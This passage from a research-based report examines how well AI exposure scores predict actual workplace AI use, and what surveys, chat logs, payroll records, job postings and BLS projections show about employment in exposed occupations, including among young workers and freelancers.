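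The score that best predicts AI use dates from before ChatGPT. Rai found that it largely measures how cognitive a job is, so it may predict use mainly by picking out desk workers. Of the three rubric scores, the one that counts only what a chatbot could do alone predicts use worst. GPT-4's 2023 ratings were least reliable on that point, and chatbots now do much of what once needed extra software. Henseke and colleagues found the opposite in Britain, but they used ratings from newer models.

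Predicting whether an individual worker uses AI is much harder. Exact occupation explains only about 18% of the variation in whether workers use AI, and the best exposure scores explain less than half as much.

### Clerks use less than predicted

The largest gaps between prediction and use are in clerical work. The predictions in the next table are the adoption rates expected at a given level of exposure, not exposure scores. They come from a straight line fitted to the zeta scores and adoption rates of all occupations.

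| Occupation | Predicted use | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% |
| Operations research analysts | 61.0% | 33.0% |
| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |
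| Computer and information research scientists | 55.1% | 87.3% |

The highest adoption rate the line can predict appears to be 61%, for an occupation in which every task is exposed. All ten of the highest-use occupations are above 78%, so the line must underpredict adoption in each of them. For computer research scientists, the gap is 32 points, and at least 26 of those would remain even if every task were rated as exposed. This limit does not explain the clerical gap.

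The figure for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. If it came from the minimum of 20 respondents, the true rate could be between about 40% and 80%, and operators who fill in online surveys may not be typical of the trade.

Clerks rank first in the ILO index and office work ranks second in the 2023 rubric, so the low reported use affects how to read both, but it doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. A company that has an AI system answer its phones has automated part of a receptionist's job, but the receptionist would truthfully report not using AI. Customer service representatives rank second on Anthropic's observed exposure, yet only 30% of them report using AI. Both figures can be right if companies build the models into their own systems.

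### Why people leave exposed tasks alone

Bick and colleagues offer a simple model of the decision. Worker i uses AI for task t if the gain in productivity, g, is at least as large as the cost of adopting it:

gₜ ≥ μₜ + ξᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here μ is the part of the cost that everyone doing the task faces, such as privacy rules, ξ is the part that follows the worker from task to task, such as weak computer skills, and ε is the part specific to that worker and task. Suppose AI would raise productivity by 50% (g = 0.5) for a medical secretary writing to patients and for a marketing analyst writing to clients. If the hospital's confidentiality rules put μ at 0.4 and the secretary's inexperience puts ξ at 0.2, the total, leaving ε aside, is 0.6, which exceeds the gain, so the secretary doesn't use AI. The analyst is equally inexperienced but has a μ of 0.1, so the total is 0.3 and the analyst uses it.

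Clerks use AI less than predicted, possibly because they often follow standard procedures, handle confidential records and must comply with rules. Some may also lack the skills or the incentive to experiment. Workers who use AI more than predicted, such as chief executives and teachers, tend to have more say in how they do their work.

The task data support the point about compliance. Workers use AI for only 7.9% of the work of checking documents for accuracy or compliance, against a predicted 27.6%, and for 14.6% of the work of preparing health documents, against a predicted 27.8%. But they use it for 50.1% of legal research, also against a predicted 27.8%, even though lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality too. Looking up a precedent needn't involve a client's details, which might explain the difference. These explanations were all made after the fact, since the survey didn't measure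 autonomy, confidentiality or skills.

In the survey, age, education, race and sex explained almost none of the variation in AI use among workers doing the same task. The task alone explained about 11% of the variation in AI use, and the task and the individual together explained 44%. Some people used AI for nearly everything they did, while others with the same duties didn't use it at all.

Learning may be one cause. Users with at least six months' experience apply AI to 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Bick and colleagues also estimate that a rise of 10 percentage points in a worker's AI use on other tasks raises use on a given task by 5 to 7 points. To separate learning from enthusiasm, they compared workers whose other tasks differ in how commonly other people use AI for them. This works only if enthusiasts don't choose jobs full of tasks where AI use is common. When the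 researchers compared people within the same detailed occupation, too little variation was left, and the estimate fell to 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The learning explanation is plausible, and if it is right, clerks' adoption could rise considerably without better models.

### Why logs and surveys disagree

Bick and colleagues compared how AI use is distributed across 332 activities in their survey and in the chat logs of three companies. The correlation with the survey is 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft. Correlations between the companies' logs are also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

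The activity "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages but only 0.1% of AI use in the survey. O\*NET lists it for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers, mostly people who edit for a living. Far more people edit at work, but O\*NET counts a lawyer's editing as part of drafting legal documents and a scientist's as part of writing up research. A classifier without information about the user's occupation will tend to label both as editing.

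The survey errs in the other direction, because its questions for lawyers and scientists never include the editing task. Its largest category of AI use is "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures", which could cover almost anything a manager does. In earlier waves the researchers asked about basic activities instead, and writing ranked first, as it does in ChatGPT's logs. The logs are therefore probably the better guide to whether AI is mostly a drafting tool, though the survey is better for identifying which occupations do the work.

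The sources also count different things. The number of chats about a task depends on how many people do it, what share of them use AI and how many chats each user has. Suppose 1,000 people write reports and 200 write code, half of each group uses AI, and each user has two chats a week about reports or 20 about code. A week's log will contain 1,000 chats about reports and 2,000 about code, even though the adoption rate is 50% for both tasks.

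The survey and the chat logs disagree less than the correlations suggest. One activity accounts for at least half of the squared difference between the survey and each log, and rankings of the activities agree better (0.35 to 0.57) than the shares do. Timing may explain part of the rest, since the Microsoft data (from 2024) and the Anthropic data (released in March 2025) both predate the first of the four survey waves. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat logs are probably inaccurate, and they name Anthropic's observed exposure among the research that relies on them. Their own index has a different weakness, because it counts someone who asks AI one question a week as much as someone who uses it all day.

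### Europe

Generative AI use started from a lower level among European workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Only 12% used generative AI for their job, ranging from under 3% to about a quarter across countries. These figures are more than two years old and are a poor guide to current use, but they are still useful for understanding which workers adopt the technology.

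Exposure strongly predicted AI use in Europe as well, especially among workers who had a degree, did more abstract work or had a say in decisions at their workplace. Workplace size and the amount of routine work made no such difference. The finding on workers' say in decisions gives measured support to the American guess about autonomy. The link between exposure and use was also stronger in countries where more people work with computers and get training.

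A gender gap in generative AI use was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Henseke cites, found that women in 11 exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, even among colleagues with the same mix of tasks. Women more often said they needed training, while men who didn't use it more often cited their employer's restrictions.

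Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) linked a representative 2024 survey of workers in Germany to administrative records. Bick and colleagues report that in this study, too, exposure scores only moderately predicted which occupations used AI. The German study attributes this to comparative advantage. Even if AI can do a task well, a worker who does it better or more cheaply has no reason to hand it over. The experienced programmers in METR's first trial may be an example. A 2026 study of German employers and employees by Arntz and colleagues found that education and job complexity were the strongest individual predictors of use, and that workers often adopted the tools informally, without waiting for their firms.

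### What workers want AI to do

Few of these surveys ask whether people would like AI to do the work. An exception is *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that produced the WORKBank database. It surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 O\*NET tasks done on a computer. Workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over each task, after considering whether they might lose their job or enjoy their work less as a result.

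Workers' average rating of how much they wanted AI to do a task was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1% of tasks overall but only 17.1% in arts, design and media. Workers were keenest to hand over repetitive work, and most often said they wanted time for more valuable things. For many creative workers, the first draft is presumably the most valuable part of the job, so they would least want AI to do it.

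The team also asked how much human involvement each task should have, on a five-level scale from AI working alone to a person doing essentially everything. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 45.2% of occupations. Workers often wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

These preferences date from early 2025, and workers may come to like tools they once distrusted, or find that their clients and employers don't ask what they prefer. Public relations specialists are in the same reluctant group, yet four in five of them now use AI at work. People can also want to keep a task and still use AI for parts of it. The preferences still matter for interpreting high exposure scores in creative work. The rubric scores tasks by whether AI could halve the time they take, and a novelist or illustrator who enjoys a task may not want to spend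 less time on it.

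## What employment and hiring records show

Surveys of workers can show who uses AI, but not whether employers have stopped offering some jobs. Payroll records, job advertisements and unemployment claims are better for that. In the United States, employment in the most exposed occupations has kept growing overall, but young people have found it harder to get into them. Economists disagree about how much of that difficulty AI has caused.

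### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by GPT-4's 2023 beta scores.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample.

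The often quoted figure of 16% comes from the previous version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which adjusted for changes that affected whole firms. The three economists now lead with the simpler comparison, partly because the adjusted estimates were sensitive to data-processing choices. By the simpler comparison, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened.

Among young people, the employment gap between exposed jobs and the least exposed ones opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because they dismissed more workers. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from the least exposed jobs. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changes the estimate, so the pattern isn't confined to programmers. Five other exposure measures, one of them for image generation, give similar results. None of the five applies the 2023 rubric with a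 newer model, though, and Yin and her co-authors found that changing the rater can reverse the sign of an employment estimate.

Employment declines are concentrated where people hand tasks over to AI. Using Anthropic's usage logs, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's automated use was associated with about 10% lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and 4% lower for those aged 26 to 30. Use in which people stay involved showed no such decline, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers in their forties. Some drafts that users sent back for changes are counted as automated, so the two categories overlap.

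### Did AI take over the juniors' drafts?

In many offices a junior employee writes the first version and a senior one corrects it. If AI can write that version, the firm still needs the senior employee but has less reason to hire another junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may now do the routine, easily checked work that firms used to hire beginners to do. This would explain the slower hiring, the age pattern and the link to automated use.

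Payroll data record job titles and pay, but not who does which tasks. As an indirect test, economists rated how much each occupation depends on codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks, and on tacit knowledge, which they pick up through experience. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely most on codified knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that link remains significant after the same adjustment.

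Job advertisements list tasks, so they give more direct evidence of task exposure than employment records do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses a sample of 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model extracted the tasks from each posting and classified them by whether AI could substantially cut the time they take. The average exposure of advertised work fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

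From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline in exposure came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, 39.5% came from changes in the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest came from the two combined. Senior postings changed mainly through the mix of jobs, while changes in tasks also mattered for junior postings. This fits the idea that firms are removing some AI-friendly work from junior roles. However, senior postings contained more exposed work than junior ones on average, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that exposed drafting is done mainly by junior staff. Advertisements can also leave out tasks that will fill much of a new employee's week.

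So the evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI is replacing drafting work that juniors did. Catalini and colleagues fear a shortage of people able to check AI's work. If AI is replacing juniors' drafting, that shortage would appear only years from now, when the juniors whom firms didn't hire would have become seniors.

### Weakness that began before ChatGPT

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% whose jobs score zero. The gap between the two unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one.

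Survey data show slower hiring of young workers into exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, the share starting a job in an unexposed occupation stayed at about 2% a month, while the share starting one in a highly exposed occupation fell by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, their entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that is barely statistically significant. There was no such fall among older workers. This slowdown can be missing from unemployment figures, because a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the survey, and one who returns to university doesn't count as unemployed.

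The timing of the rise in unemployment risk makes it harder to attribute to AI. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims up to October 2025 and found that the risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its launch. The rise followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Once they allowed for interest rates, exposure after the launch explained almost nothing more. Graduates from 2021 onward also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and the gaps opened before ChatGPT.

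These findings don't fully contradict the payroll study, since new graduates often can't claim unemployment insurance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for interest rates, and their estimate for the youngest workers barely changed. But their measure of each occupation's sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

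They also see the earlier trend in their own data. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 or so points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, bringing the gap back near its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and are hard to explain as a return to normal.

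Education is the most serious complication. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed jobs from 18% to 9%. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates, so the data contain few comparisons that could separate the effect of AI from other changes affecting graduates. If AI does what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the unadjusted gap includes that effect too.

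The size of the gap may also be particular to ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points), which employ many technical and creative workers.

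Even a perfect comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations measures only a relative change. Suppose each group would have employed 1,000 young people without AI, and AI leads 50 people to take unexposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Exposed occupations then employ 950 young people and unexposed ones 1,050, a difference of 9.5%, though nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.9%, so growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would test its effect more directly, but firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may already have been growing faster or cutting staff.

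### Exposed occupations at all ages

Over a longer period, exposed occupations have grown faster than others. The Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares average US employment in 2017–2019 with the average for January 2023 to June 2026. The table gives the estimated change for occupations with no exposure and for those with an exposure score of 3.5, the highest in Pew's chart.

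| Workers | Change in unexposed occupations | Change in highly exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −4.9% | +17.8% |
| Women | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| Both | −2.55% | +9.3% |

Men's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while women's grew at nearly the same rate in both. Smith attributes the gap largely to workers without a bachelor's degree. The comparison omits data from 2020 to 2022, but the change it measures still includes growth in those years, so it can't show what has happened since ChatGPT's release. The same limit applies to *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper in which Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found that occupations with high scores on Microsoft's AI applicability measure gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024.

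### Freelance writers, translators and designers

Payroll data miss many creative workers because they are self-employed. Slator, a publication on the language industry, reports that 32% of US translators and interpreters were self-employed in 2023. Records from online freelance marketplaces cover some of these people. These records also reflect the effects of a new tool quickly, because clients buy one small job at a time.

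Wang and colleagues report that older studies generally found that generative AI reduced demand or earnings in tasks such as writing and translation. In one of them, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in affected occupations on the platform Upwork received about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less a month after the new tools appeared. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. These studies cover the early months of generative AI, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

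Newer evidence comes from the spending records of firms that use the corporate card company Ramp. According to the careers site New Bearings, more than half of the businesses that paid freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Spending on the platforms fell from 0.66% to 0.14% of company budgets, while spending on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. Graphic design was among the freelance categories that fell the most.

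The study estimates that firms replaced each dollar of freelance work with three cents of AI. At that rate, the fall of 0.52 percentage points would have required about 0.016 points of AI spending, so firms must have spent nearly all of their AI budgets on other things. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and a firm that leaves a freelance platform can still pay the same illustrator directly. Even so, the evidence of lost work is stronger for freelance writing and design than for creative employees.

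### Official job counts and projections

Government job counts show losses mainly in clerical and sales work. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports on 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. If the group had grown at the average rate, it would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most.

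The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show no simple link between exposure to AI and job decline. The bureau expects employment of data scientists to grow 34.6% between 2025 and 2035, among the fastest rates of any occupation, because employers will want people to develop and use AI. The table compares projections for other occupations with GPT-4's 2023 beta scores.

| Occupation | 2023 score | Projected change in jobs, 2025–2035 |
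|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.941 | −6% (2024–2034) |
| Writers and authors | 0.875 | 0% |
| Software developers (projection includes testers) | 0.868 | +10% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.833 | −26% |
| Technical writers | 0.700 | +1% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 0.600 | +21.8% |
| All occupations | – | +3.5% |

Writers, software developers and data entry keyers have similar exposure scores but very different job prospects. BLS expects scientific occupations to grow by 7.5% and sales occupations to shrink by 1.4%, although their average scores are almost identical (0.461 and 0.462). It expects office work to lose 752,100 jobs and says generative AI may limit demand for some jobs in arts, design and media. TechInformed notes that BLS does not attribute the decline in data entry jobs to AI alone.

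The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections are weak evidence about AI in either direction. BLS assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past and that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so its method can't project mass unemployment. BLS says the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete now doubles every few months. BLS staff also used the exposure scores of Felten and Eloundou and their colleagues to choose which occupations to study for possible effects of AI, so the projections aren't independent of those scores. Even so, Massenkoff and McCrory found that scores from Eloundou's rubric, unlike observed exposure, had no correlation with projected growth.
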